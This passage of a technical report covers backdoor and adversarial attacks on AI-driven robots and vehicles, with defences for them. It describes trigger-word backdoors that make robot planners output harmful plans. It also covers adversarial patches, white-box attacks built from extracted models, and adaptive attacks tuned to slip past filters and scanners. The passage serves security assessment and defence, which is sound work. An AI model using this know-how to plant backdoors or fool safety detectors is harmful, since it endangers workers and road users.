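The researchers present the low rates in the last column as evidence of stealth, but 2.5% is still high for a hidden backdoor. If each random word independently had that chance of producing a harmful plan, a tester who added 100 different words to instructions would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one such plan. At 1.6%, the chance would be about 80%. This simple test might therefore expose these versions, but ordinary accuracy tests do not include it. The researchers also argue that multiple triggers make a backdoor harder for existing scanners to find, because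 they look for one dominant trigger. They left a formal study of defences to later work.

In a physical demonstration, a robot arm on a wheeled base received the instruction "serve apple herical", in which "herical" was the trigger. The resulting plan ended with cutting a toy hand instead of the apple. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but it gives no success rate on hardware. An attacker also needs to get the trigger into the instruction, either by accessing the robot's commands or through an unsuspecting user. The team has since developed PROTEA, a program that checks plans before the robot acts on them.

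An attacker can use other triggers without access to the instruction. The red mug and blue cube in the AttackVLA tests only had to be visible to a camera. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the movements of other cars as the trigger for an end-to-end driving model. An attacker could activate the backdoor by driving in a certain way nearby, and investigators would find no sticker or sign afterwards.

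Ordinary tests can also miss contaminated training data that has no trigger, because test data from the same archive can contain the same mistakes. This can happen when a factory uses old process data both to train and to test a monitor.

### From a purchased machine to a white-box attack

An attacker can train an approximate copy of a robot's model by recording the robot's behaviour. An attacker who buys the robot and extracts the model file gets the exact parameters. They can then run the model on another computer, calculate how each pixel of an adversarial patch affects its output, and test the patch as often as necessary before using it against other machines with the same software. Extracting the model from one car therefore allows a white-box attack on other cars that run it, even if the attacker has never touched them.

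The road sign tests show how much extraction can help, since the SIB attack nearly always fooled the detector it was optimised for but seldom fooled any other. Even after extraction, the patch still has to work through a real camera, outlast the car's tracking and affect its braking.

In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent gained administrator access to the driver assistance computer of a Tesla Model S and studied its neural networks. They then designed an image that started the automatic wipers, and small stickers on the road that led the car towards the oncoming lane. Tesla has replaced that software many times since, so the case shows how such an attack works but is not evidence of a weakness in current cars.

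The weak protection of Unitree's updates could also help attackers extract models, because anyone who can decrypt the firmware can search it for model files and read any that Unitree has not protected separately. If a manufacturer builds its robot on a published model such as OpenVLA or π0, attackers can skip extraction, download the published model and use it to prepare a transfer attack on the robot's similar model.

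### What a supplier can demonstrate

Few robot companies train their own language models. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the MuTRAP researchers, says this makes the attack practical, because a company may use a model from a third party that has better equipment or knows more about kitchens or warehouses (Patel, 2026, *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*). The customer then has to rely on the supplier's evidence.

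| Evidence from the supplier | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the model file | The customer received the same file that the supplier tested | Whether that file already contained a backdoor |
| Accuracy on the customer's own data | The model works under those conditions | What it does when a trigger appears |
| List of datasets and their origins | Which data the supplier says it used | Poisoned examples in those data, or data missing from the list |
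| Training data and code | Another team can repeat the training and compare the results | Poison in the shared data, which the repeat would reproduce |
| Results of specified attacks | How often those attacks succeeded | Attacks nobody tried |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from every bit of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a customer can detect a file that someone replaced during delivery. No comparable check exists for a backdoor, because nothing marks the weights that cause harmful behaviour. Further training by the customer does not reliably remove a backdoor, because an attacker can design it to survive later updates.

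A record of datasets, weights and versions is most useful after someone finds a problem. Suppose a manufacturer learns that a labelling contractor marked pictures of cracked castings as "good" for three months. If the record is complete, the manufacturer can identify the models trained on those pictures and the factories that use them. Otherwise, it may have to retrain every model or leave some of the affected models in service.

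The record has to include small additions as well as the main model. The 64-token soft prompt used in MuTRAP adds 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers to a model like Llama-2-7B, equal to about 0.004% of its weight count. A customer who checked only the main model's hash would find it unchanged, because the backdoor is entirely in those added numbers.

A supplier's record describes only the files the supplier delivered. To know what a robot is running now, the owner has to compare the hashes of the installed files with those in the record. If the robot's own computer performs that comparison, an intruder with administrator rights can replace the model and falsify the result.

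## How is a vulnerability assessment carried out, from model to machine?

Engineers use a vulnerability assessment to find out how a robot's model fails and whether a failure would hurt anyone, since a hash can only confirm which model is running. They define what the machine does and under which conditions, trace possible injuries back to model errors, write a threat model, choose attacks and decide what will count as success. Then they test, look for the cause of each failure, fix it and test again.

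### What the robot does and where

An imaginary robot carries boxes through a factory at 2 m/s. It has a camera and a model that detects people. When the model finds a person nearby, the software slows the robot to 0.5 m/s. A laser scanner at shin height, which uses no AI, stops the robot if anything appears within 2.2 metres ahead.

Real designs combine similar parts, and an assessment has to include all of them. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) describes robots that track warehouse workers with cameras and plan routes around them, and others that stop or back away when a LiDAR senses a person approaching. In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025), clear, warning and critical zones around the robot determine how it behaves. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025)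 lists further safeguards, including pressure-sensitive bumpers, proximity sensors and emergency stops.

The engineers also write down the operating conditions, such as the lighting on each shift, the clothes people wear and how high staff stack the boxes. The camera can see a standing adult's head behind a 1.2-metre stack but not behind a two-metre one, so if the night shift stacks boxes that high, an accident could happen without any attack.

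### From an injury back to a missed person

*Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes deep learning models as too opaque for traditional code review and reports that manual testing remains common in industry. But engineers can start from an injury and work out which model errors could lead to it.

Suppose a worker stands behind a stack of boxes beside the aisle. From 8 metres away, the camera clearly sees the worker's head and shoulders, but the scanner detects only the boxes. The worker then steps out one metre in front of the robot. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the formula used earlier for cars gives a stopping distance of 0.23 metres at 0.5 m/s and 1.93 metres at 2 m/s. A robot that has already slowed to 0.5 m/s therefore stops in time, while one still at its full speed of 2 m/s hits the worker at about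 1.7 m/s.

The robot travels 1.85 metres while it reacts and slows from 2 to 0.5 m/s. The model therefore has to detect the worker at least 2.85 metres away for the robot to be slow enough at one metre. The first clear view is at 8 metres, so the model has about 2.6 seconds, or 26 images at ten per second, to detect the worker.

If the worker stands in the open instead, the scanner stops the robot in time even if the model misses the worker in every image. The tests should therefore concentrate on places like the stack of boxes, where the model's error is dangerous because the camera can capture a person but the scanner can't detect them. The engineers repeat this exercise for other harms. For instance, a false detection makes the robot crawl, which could block an emergency exit.

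### Attackers, attacks and success criteria

In this example, the attacker is a temporary worker who wants to cause an injury or delay deliveries. The attacker can hang up a poster, hand out printed shirts, smear the lens or point a lamp at the camera, but cannot open the robot. The engineers test two levels of attacker knowledge. In the white-box case, the attacker has bought the same robot and extracted its model. In the black-box case, the attacker uses a public detector to develop the printed patterns.

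Which attacks to test depends on what the attacker can reach. A printed shirt should be included because the T-shirt pattern described earlier caused collisions in simulated car runs. Each attack needs a control, such as a shirt with a random pattern in the same colours.

The assessors set the success criteria before the first run, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. At model level, the attack succeeds if the model does not detect the worker in any image between 8 and 2.85 metres. At system level, it succeeds if the robot comes within one metre of the worker at more than 0.5 m/s. This separation violation counts as a success even if nobody gets hurt.

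Counting only collisions would miss some successful attacks. The attack in *Beyond Crash* (2026) is meant to lead a car along a route the attacker has chosen while the car appears to drive normally, so the evaluation checks whether the car follows that route. A similar attack on the factory robot might send a delivery to the wrong door.

### What to measure

The table applies five common measures to the robot.

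| Measure | Meaning for the robot | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of unaltered images in which the model finds the worker | Any deliberate change |
| Attack success rate | Share of trials in which the attack meets its criterion | Failures that would have happened without the attack |
| Worst-case performance | Share of images in which the model finds the worker despite any change within a set limit | Changes outside the limit |
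| Separation violations | Number of runs in which the robot comes too close too fast | Which part failed, and how narrow the other escapes were |
| Time to detection | Seconds from the first clear view to the first detection | Whether the robot acts on the detection |

Time to detection can reveal a danger that doesn't show up in the success rates. If a shirt delays detection from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds and the robot still slows down with only 0.1 seconds to spare, the attack counts as a failure. With a slightly faster robot or a worn brake, the same delay could lead to an injury.

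Worst-case performance is harder to measure than the others, because nobody can try every possible change to an image. Suppose the model finds the worker in 970 of 1,000 unaltered images, and an attack search then defeats it in 400 of these. Worst-case performance is then at most 57%, and could be lower because a better search might defeat the model in more images. If someone also proves mathematically that no change within the limit can defeat the model in 310 of the images, worst-case performance is at least 31%.

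### Five stages of testing

Testers usually begin with cheap tests and move towards realistic ones.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, on single images | Which of thousands of patterns change the model's output | The camera, movement and all other software |
| Recorded data from real drives | Whether errors last long enough to affect tracking and planning | The machine's response, because the recording stays the same |
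| Closed-loop simulation | Whether errors lead to a violation as the robot moves | Real lenses, glare, floors and brakes |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays and dropped images on the robot's own computer | The lens, the wheels and usually the scene |
| Closed test site | The complete chain from a printed pattern to the robot's movement | Rare conditions and large numbers of runs |

For closed-loop simulation, the platform in *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) generates realistic camera images from a simulated traffic scene and gives them to a driving model. The model plans a path, the simulator moves the car along it, and the platform generates the next images from the new position.

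"Hardware in the loop" can refer to two different tests. In *FaultGene* (2026), a simulator sends camera images to a real driving computer ten times a second and receives control commands a hundred times a second, so the loop is closed. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) instead replays recordings on a car's computers, which tests whether the software keeps up but not where the car would go. "System level" can also be ambiguous. *AD²* (2026) uses it for tests of a whole driving system on recorded data, although no vehicle moves. A test report should therefore state whether the machine's actions changed its next inputs, whatever the stage is called.

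Some platforms cover several stages. *MetAdv* (2025) includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks, and connects simulation, hardware and real vehicles. This connection makes it easier to use the same attack at each stage and find where it stops working.

### Do results on recordings predict failures on the road?

Testers who take only the strongest attacks from each stage to the next assume that the earlier tests rank the attacks correctly. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco tested a related assumption with 72 ordinary disturbances, such as rain, blur and missing LiDAR points. They applied the disturbances first to a 128-second recording and then to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h on a public street. They tested two driving programs, an end-to-end camera model that only steered and a modular program that detected obstacles with LiDAR. The table contrasts four of the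 disturbances.

| Disturbance | Average effect on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: raindrops | Squared steering error of 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Camera: JPEG compression | Squared steering error of 0.35 | Steered too sharply at the three highest severities |
| LiDAR: random loss of points | 74% of detections kept | Completed the route at the highest severity |
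| LiDAR: impulse noise | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three severities |

The steering error on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failures on the road, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For lost LiDAR detections, the correlation was 0.40. Recordings are therefore useful for finding likely problems but not for ruling out a disturbance. Lambertenghi and colleagues observed that obstacles briefly disappeared and reappeared during real LiDAR runs, which may have disrupted planning even though the average detection rate was high.

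They also report that none of the five worst camera cases on the recording were among the five worst on the road. This comparison means little, because the results list only one road outcome per disturbance and severity. A failure rate based on one run is either 0% or 100%, so many cases tie for worst. They also started testing at the highest severity and stopped at the first success, assuming that milder versions were safe. But for about a quarter of the camera disturbances, the error on the recording did not rise steadily with severity.

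Some disturbances took too long to compute for road tests. Each change to the LiDAR data had to be made within 200 milliseconds, but two detailed snow simulations took more than 20 seconds on average. A simplified version took under two milliseconds. An attack that needs heavy computing for every image has the same problem, but a printed pattern needs no computing once it is on the wall.

The study did not include attacks designed to fool a model, so it can't show how well such attacks can be ranked using recordings. Its results are still a good reason for the factory engineers to take a few low-ranked patterns to the test site along with the strongest ones.

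### Two studies on physical platforms

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) measured attacks on a small camera-guided robot car moving at 1 to 2 m/s. The researchers ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. They assumed an intruder who already had access to the car's software. Only one attack, which projected false lane lines onto the floor, worked from outside. The table shows some of the results, with steering deviation in the model's output units.

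| Attack | Mean steering deviation | Drop in images processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| Image altered in one step | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| Image altered in ten steps | 0.419 | 68.5% |
| Model's output replaced | 0.723 | 0.3% |
| Images delayed | 0.067 | 75.4% |
| False lane lines projected | 0.274 | None |

Replacing the output had the largest average effect on steering, which supports the earlier point that an intruder with this much access has little need to fool the model. The delay attack barely changed the steering, but it could matter more for the factory robot. If the robot lost three quarters of its images, its model would have only six or seven chances to detect the worker instead of 26.

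The slowdown during the ten-step attack came from preparing the attack on board, because the car's own computer calculated the altered images while the car was driving. An attacker who prepares a pattern in advance would not cause it. The attack began with a random change of up to 1 unit per pixel, followed by ten steps of 0.01. These steps could move a pixel by at most 0.1 in total, so most of the change was probably random noise rather than the result of a search.

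Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither lane departures nor collisions. Some of their statistics are also doubtful. They mark the delay attack's average 1,317% increase in processing time as highly significant, but its 95% interval runs from −1,104% to 3,738%, which includes zero. They also report that 3.2% of runs with the ten-step attack failed to converge, which is impossible with ten runs. The study is useful evidence that different attacks affect steering and timing in different ways, but it does not show how dangerous the attacks are.

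Mohan and colleagues tested their attacks on a full-size Audi Q8. The car's software summarised each moment in 97 numbers, covering its own motion, the lane and the ten nearest road users. The researchers altered these numbers while three path-planning models processed live data at three junctions. Without an attack, the average error in the planned path stayed below 0.08 metres. A one-step attack produced errors of 1.9 to 3.0 metres at the end of the path, and a ten-step attack produced errors of 5.3 to 8.0 metres there.

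The attack could change each number by up to 0.05, whatever the number described. In a position measured in metres, that is a harmless 5 centimetres, but in lane curvature, if measured per metre as usual, it can turn a straight lane into a bend with a 20-metre radius. The attack could also make fractional changes to the markers for whether an object exists, which are normally exactly 0 or 1. A real attacker might be unable to produce fractional values, and a simple check could reject them.

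Mohan and colleagues did not compare the changes found by their search with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the error random changes would also have caused. They report that the simplest model had the largest errors, but this was true at only one of the three junctions. The test ran in real time but was not closed-loop, so a wrong path could not lead to a worse position and then a larger error, and the car's controls could not correct it.

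### Attack search and formal verification

An attack search looks for one harmful change. If it finds one, the model is vulnerable. If it finds none, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. Formal verification instead tries to prove that no harmful change exists within a limit *ε*:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every *δ* with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the image, and *δᵢ* is the change to pixel *i*. A tiny network with two inputs shows how a proof can work and why it may fail. Suppose the network reports a person if this score exceeds 0.3:

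*s* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) − max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

For *x*₁ = 1.0 and *x*₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.6. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.4, so the network still reports the person. A simple verifier calculates a range for each term separately. The first term is at least 1.1 and the second at most 0.9, so the verifier's lower bound on the score is 0.2. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so the proof fails although no attack exists. The bound is too low because the verifier uses *x*₁ = 0.9 in one term and *x*₁ = 1.1 in the other.

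With a limit of 0.05, the same method gives a minimum of 0.4 and the proof succeeds. The verifier can certify this input for changes up to just under 0.075, while real attacks start to work at 0.15. Between those values, the simple method can't determine whether an attack is possible.

More exact methods can close this gap, but they take a lot of computation. Khedher, Awadid and colleagues explain in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* that exact methods divide a network into linear pieces, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the network's size. Approximate methods are faster because they calculate a region that contains every possible output but may also contain impossible ones. Verification may be infeasible for a complex model or for inputs with many values, such as large images.

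A certified bound covers one model, one input and one kind of change. If engineers certify the robot's detector for small changes to every pixel, the proof doesn't cover a printed shirt, which changes a few pixels a great deal. It also doesn't cover the next image, taken from half a metre closer. The proof only establishes that the detector's output stays the same, not that the output is correct or that the robot slows down. It can therefore hold for a model that misses the worker in both the original image and the changed versions.

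### How many runs are enough?

Runs at a test site are expensive, so testers often do only a few. If a printed shirt causes a separation violation in all three runs, its true success rate could still be far below 100%. The 95% interval is about 29% to 100%. The lower end is 29% because, at that rate, three successes in a row would happen about 2.5% of the time (0.29³), which is the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval. If none of the three runs succeeds, the interval is 0% to 71%.

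Ruling out even a low success rate takes many more runs. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of *n* runs without a success would be 0.99*ⁿ*, which falls below 5% at 299 runs. Testers therefore need about 300 runs without a success to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. This is a one-sided calculation, because only the upper limit matters. The stricter 2.5% used for the three-run intervals would require 368 runs. At two minutes per run, 300 runs take ten hours.

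The formulas assume the runs are independent and conditions stay the same. If the same worker stands at the same corner under the same lamp 300 times, the result mainly applies to that worker, corner and lamp. Varying the conditions makes the result apply more widely.

The more attacks testers try, the more likely it is that one will appear to work by chance. Suppose the robot misses the worker in 10% of approaches without any attack. A useless poster then has a 2.8% chance of appearing to succeed in at least two of three runs. If testers try 50 useless posters, the chance that at least one does so is about 76%. Testers should therefore run the apparent winner again and base its success rate only on the new runs.

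These intervals describe how often one attack works, because every run in the sample used that attack. They do not limit how often a better attack could succeed. In the stop sign simulations described earlier, the original RP₂ pattern caused no violations in ten runs at 40 km/h, which gives an interval of 0% to 31%. The redesigned pattern caused a violation in all ten. The interval was correct for the original pattern, but the detector was still vulnerable to the redesigned one. More runs with the original pattern would not have shown this.

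### The Confiance.ai method

Confiance.ai, a French research programme, combined several of these techniques in a procedure for industry. The French state funded the programme from 2021, and its founding members include Airbus, Renault and Thales, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024). The programme was due to end in late 2024. The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit launched in 2025, now updates the programme's guidelines and tools.

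Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe the part for testing with altered data. It starts from a requirement that states how much the model's results may change at a given strength of disturbance. For the factory robot, the requirement might be that a certain amount of blur lowers the detection rate by no more than 2 percentage points. The engineer chooses a tool, applies the blur to the test images and compares the results with those for the original images. What happens next depends on the difference:

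- If it is within the limit, the model meets the requirement.
- If it is slightly above the limit, the engineer reduces the blur until the difference is small enough, or continues towards zero blur to map the model's whole range.
- If it is far above the limit, the engineer stops and reports the result.

The method requires a company to choose a limit before it sees the results, and reducing the blur until the model passes shows how far it falls short. But a model that passes only with less blur has not met the original requirement. Awadid and Robert do not define "slightly", so two engineers could treat the same result differently. Comparing results only with the model's normal performance can also hide a poor model. For example, a detector that finds 60% of people in clear images and 59% in blurred ones would pass.

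Khedher and colleagues place this kind of testing in a sequence that starts with formal verification, moves to attacks if verification isn't feasible, and then to defences if the attacks succeed. Elsewhere in the same paper they recommend starting with attacks, because a network that fails against known attacks isn't ready to be verified. Starting with attacks makes more sense for most camera models, because an attack that succeeds in minutes saves the time a long proof would take.

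The tools cover different disturbances. One runs known attacks from the open-source library ART. AIMOS, from the French research institute CEA-List, checks whether a model's output changes as it should when the input changes. CEA-List presents this technique as a way to automate reliability testing. For the robot, one rule could be that mirroring the image should also mirror the box around the worker. Other tools simulate vibration, dead pixels and poor focus, or add noise to sensor readings over time.

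The industrial evidence is difficult to judge. Renault used the methods to evaluate an AI system for inspecting welds on vehicle frames, which quality managers had been reluctant to use. IRT SystemX calls this the first evaluation of the complete method but gives no robustness figures. Awadid and Robert also mention trials in weld inspection and demand forecasting, but the detailed results are confidential. The robustness procedure tests only the model, so a company still has to find out what the machine does when the model fails.

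### Finding the cause and testing the repair

To find out why the robot did not slow down, engineers compare its records from an attacked run and a control run. They look for the first difference in the image, the detections, the worker's tracked position, the speed command or the wheel speed. Suppose the model detected the worker in two of every three images, but the tracker needed three detections in a row. Retraining the model might help, but changing the tracker would be quicker.

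Engineers can confirm such a diagnosis by feeding the correct detections into the software while the worker still wears the printed shirt. If the robot then slows down, the later software works and the fault lies in detection. Engineers can also learn from where failures occur, since a failure that depends on the place may have a local remedy. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that failures clustered on particular stretches of the street, and many different LiDAR disturbances led to collisions at the same early point.

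For the factory robot, the simplest remedy may be to keep the corner free of boxes or make the robot slow down there every time. Slowing down makes deliveries take longer, but a missed detection no longer causes the accident. Retraining the model keeps the robot fast, but safety still depends on the model.

The Passat study tested a repair. The researchers retrained the camera model with disturbed images, then drove the original and retrained versions through real sun glare, raindrops, mud on the windscreen and wet roads, three times in each condition. The retrained model completed all 12 runs and the original completed one. For a single condition, three successes against none is weak evidence, because the confidence intervals overlap. The 12 runs together are convincing evidence of an improvement on that street, but the retrained model's failure rate could still be as high as about 22%,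 using the same one-sided calculation as for the 300 runs.

After a repair, the engineers repeat the old attacks and the control runs, and check that accuracy on unaltered inputs has not fallen. They also have to compute new attack patterns for the repaired model, because retesting with an old pattern only shows whether the model resists that pattern.

### Safe test sites

An attack test deliberately makes a machine behave dangerously, so the first runs need a soft dummy in place of the worker. The robot starts at low speed, and a person outside its path holds an emergency stop that doesn't depend on its computer. If the attack includes false messages, the testers disconnect the robot from the factory network. After the test, they remove every poster they used so that it can't affect other robots.

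The Passat drove on a public street, where it could have hit parked cars, while the LiDAR and sign recognition tests described earlier took place away from traffic. A public street makes a test more realistic, but passers-by have not agreed to take part, so deliberate attacks should be tested on a closed site.

A smaller company may need outside help. The *AI Assessment Catalogue* lists assessment tools available through Citcom.ai, a European network of test facilities, and companies can ask the facilities for an assessment. The catalogue also covers software such as a bias test for language models, so a robot manufacturer should first ask whether a facility can test moving machines.

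### Telling the manufacturer

Outsiders who find a weakness should normally report it to the manufacturer privately and agree on a publication date. A useful report includes the software version, the threat model, the pattern as a printable file, the distances and lighting, and the results of the control runs. Without these details, the manufacturer may not be able to reproduce the failure.

While the manufacturer retrains the model and repeats the tests, owners need a temporary measure, such as a lower speed limit. Publishing the pattern early lets attackers use it before the model is fixed, but never publishing it prevents owners from testing their own robots. Withholding the cars' names also means drivers can't find out whether theirs was the one that missed the stop signs in the commercial tests.

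### Testing again after an update

A model update may stop an old patch from working and introduce a new weakness. The engineers therefore keep their patterns, test positions and results, and repeat the cheap tests with every new version. They also compute new patterns and return to the test site with the strongest and a few others.

Updates that leave the model unchanged can also make the robot unsafe. Suppose the manufacturer raises the robot's speed from 2 to 2.5 m/s. The robot must then detect the worker at 3.75 metres instead of 2.85. A shirt that hides the worker until 3.5 metres was harmless before the update but now causes a separation violation. The stopping distance also grows to 2.83 metres, longer than the scanner's 2.2-metre zone, so the scanner no longer stops the robot in time, even in an open aisle.

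Engineers should choose which tests to repeat based on what has changed. New camera settings require new images and new printed tests, while new braking software requires closed-loop runs. Researchers also keep finding new attacks, so the list of attacks needs updates, and an assessment can expire even if nobody changes the robot. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) proposes a shared repository to which AI providers could add new test methods, since fixed standards become outdated.

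## Which defences work, and against which attackers?

After a failed test, engineers can retrain the model, filter its inputs, compare readings from different sensors, check the model's plans, or limit the machine's movements regardless of what the model outputs. Every option lowers accuracy, adds delay or reduces availability (the share of time the machine can do its job).

| Defence | Main cost | Attacker it can stop | Attacker who may get past it |
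|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks | Long training, sometimes lower accuracy | One who reuses a known kind of attack | One with a new kind of pattern |
| Certified protection against patches | Many runs of the model per image | One whose patches stay within the certified size and number | One with a bigger patch or more patches |
| Input checks | Delay, and erased parts of the scene | One who doesn't know about the check | One who designs the patch to pass the check |
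| Comparison between sensors and over time | False alarms when sensors disagree for innocent reasons | One who can reach only one sensor | One who deceives several sensors consistently |
| Plan checking | Rejected safe plans, extra model runs | One who plants harmful steps in a plan | One who also deceives the checker |
| Independent limit on motion | Slower work, unnecessary stops | One who controls the model's output | One who deceives the limit's own sensor |

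### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the correct answer for each altered image:

minimise over *θ*: E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

An inner search finds the allowed change *δ* that makes the loss *L* largest, and training then adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to reduce that loss. If the inner search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation, but the finished model runs as fast as before.

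Adversarial training mainly teaches a model to resist the kinds of change tried during training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against patches, mostly ones that hide people from detectors. One defence, Adyolo, uses adversarial training to recognise patches. The researchers retrained it on a large new collection of patches and scored how well the protected detectors found people, from 0 to 100. Adyolo scored between 71 and 79 against five kinds of patch from the collection, but only 22 against AdvCloak, a kind that was not in it. The same retraining raised another defence, SAC, from 4 to 71 against AdvCloak. Varied training data can therefore help against new attacks, but not reliably.

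### What a certificate covers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the output. PatchCleanser, one of the defences that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed, offers this proof for image classifiers against patches that cover up to 2% of the image. It masks parts of the image, with the masks chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it.

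The program runs the classifier once for each mask. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer, because one of them came from an image with no visible patch. If they disagree, it takes each masked image that gave a minority answer, adds second masks one at a time, and rejects the answer if any second mask changes it. The proof holds for every image that the classifier labels correctly under all pairs of masks.

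With 36 masks and 10 milliseconds per run, the first round alone takes 0.36 seconds if the runs follow one another, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres in that time. The proof also requires the correct label, which is available for test images but not on the road, so the car's software can't check whether the proof covers the image it is processing.

Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for detectors, including ObjectSeeker. With one patch in the scene, ObjectSeeker raised the YOLOv3 detector's score from 32 to 69, while the uncertified defence NutNet raised it to 87. ObjectSeeker's proof assumes a maximum number of patches, and the computation required grows exponentially with that number. An attacker can exceed the maximum by adding another patch, such as a poster, although a second patch barely changed ObjectSeeker's score in the tests.

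### Filtering the image

Input checks look for a patch and remove it before the detector processes the image. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that don't look like ordinary images, and PAD uses a large segmentation model to find regions that don't fit the rest of the scene.

Across all 11 detectors, the average score under attack was 31 without a defence and about 76 with either NutNet or PAD. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving vehicle. NutNet took 71 milliseconds, but at 20 images a second a new image arrives every 50 milliseconds, so NutNet would need faster hardware or have to skip some images.

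PAD also did worse than many other defences when the researchers photographed printed patches, because it often classified people as patches and removed them from the image. The detector then missed those people, as the attacker intended.

Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog, were the hardest to filter out, and SAC had almost no effect on two kinds of them. But these patches were also weaker attacks in these tests. With no defence, detectors still scored 71 to 73 against them, compared with 34 to 44 against three kinds of more conspicuous patch.

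### When the attacker knows the defence

An attacker who designs an attack with knowledge of the defence carries out an adaptive attack. The usual method adds a second term to the search for a patch:

minimise over *δ*: *L*(*δ*) + *μ* · *D*(*δ*)

*L* is small when the patch fools the detector, *D* is small when the defence finds nothing suspicious, and *μ* sets their relative weight. Against LGS, for example, *D* can measure sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The search then produces a smooth patch that the filter leaves unchanged. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks could substantially bypass existing defences and that SAC was especially easy to defeat.

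Two defences, Jedi and Zmask, held up better because they look for properties that patches need to work. Jedi searches for regions with unusually irregular detail, and Zmask for regions that produce excessive activity inside the detector. An attacker can suppress these properties, but the patch then fools the detector less often.

PAD and DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, also resisted adaptive attacks relatively well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of PAD's model and the randomness in DIFFender's, which make it hard to calculate how each pixel affects the result. This is a weaker reason for confidence, because some attackers don't need that calculation. For example, the textured ball that disrupted robot arms came from a search that only made random changes and observed the results. PAD takes 30 seconds per image, so a thousand such trials against it would take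 about eight hours.

A test that uses only older patches shows how well a defence works against attackers who did not expect it. Once a manufacturer installs the defence in a product that anyone can buy, attackers can study it and adjust their patches.

### Comparing sensors and moments

Consistency checks compare readings from several sensors, or from one sensor at successive moments. If a pedestrian's position jumps by one metre between images taken 0.05 seconds apart, the implied speed is 20 metres per second and the software can reject the measurement. PhySense, another defence in the review by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, uses physical limits of this kind. An adaptive attacker can instead shift the false position by only 7 centimetres per image, which matches a normal walking speed.

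Time-Travel, also in the review, compares a road sign with older pictures of the same place, and reportedly detected every adversarial sign it was tested on. But it only works where older pictures exist, and it may reject a genuine sign that the road authority has just changed.

Engineers also have to decide what the machine does when its sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of obstacles and report a false obstacle in 1% of clear scenes, and that their errors are independent.

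| Rule | Missed obstacles | Unnecessary braking |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 2% |
| Brake only if both do | 2% | 0.01% |

Under the first rule, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one to cause a false stop. The second rule reverses this. The frustum attack, which adds false LiDAR points in the direction of a real car, shows that two sensors can agree even when one is wrong.

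### AD² and its perfect score

*AD²* includes a closed-loop study of camera attacks and a detector for them. Two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove a 1.13-kilometre route through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. Both agents combine camera images with LiDAR data, and the three attacks changed only the images. The first blurred them, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second added coloured stripes, as electromagnetic interference can. The third added a faint digital pattern designed to make object detectors report objects that don't exist. The attacker had no access to either agent.

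The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The table gives the scores under the blur attack.

| Images blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every eleventh | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Every fourth | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Constant blur reduced each agent's score by at least 98%. The other attacks gave erratic results. With severe stripes on every image, Transfuser scored 0.3, but with the same stripes on every fourth image it scored 100. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its attacked runs, higher than its score with no attack. The scores correspond to whole numbers of offences, such as 60 for a single collision with a car, so each probably comes from one run. The collapse of both agents under constant blur is convincing,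 but the moderate differences may be due to chance.

The detector compares overlapping views from three cameras and two successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 clean ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card. An earlier detector, CyberDet, reached 98.1% accuracy and took 0.26 milliseconds.

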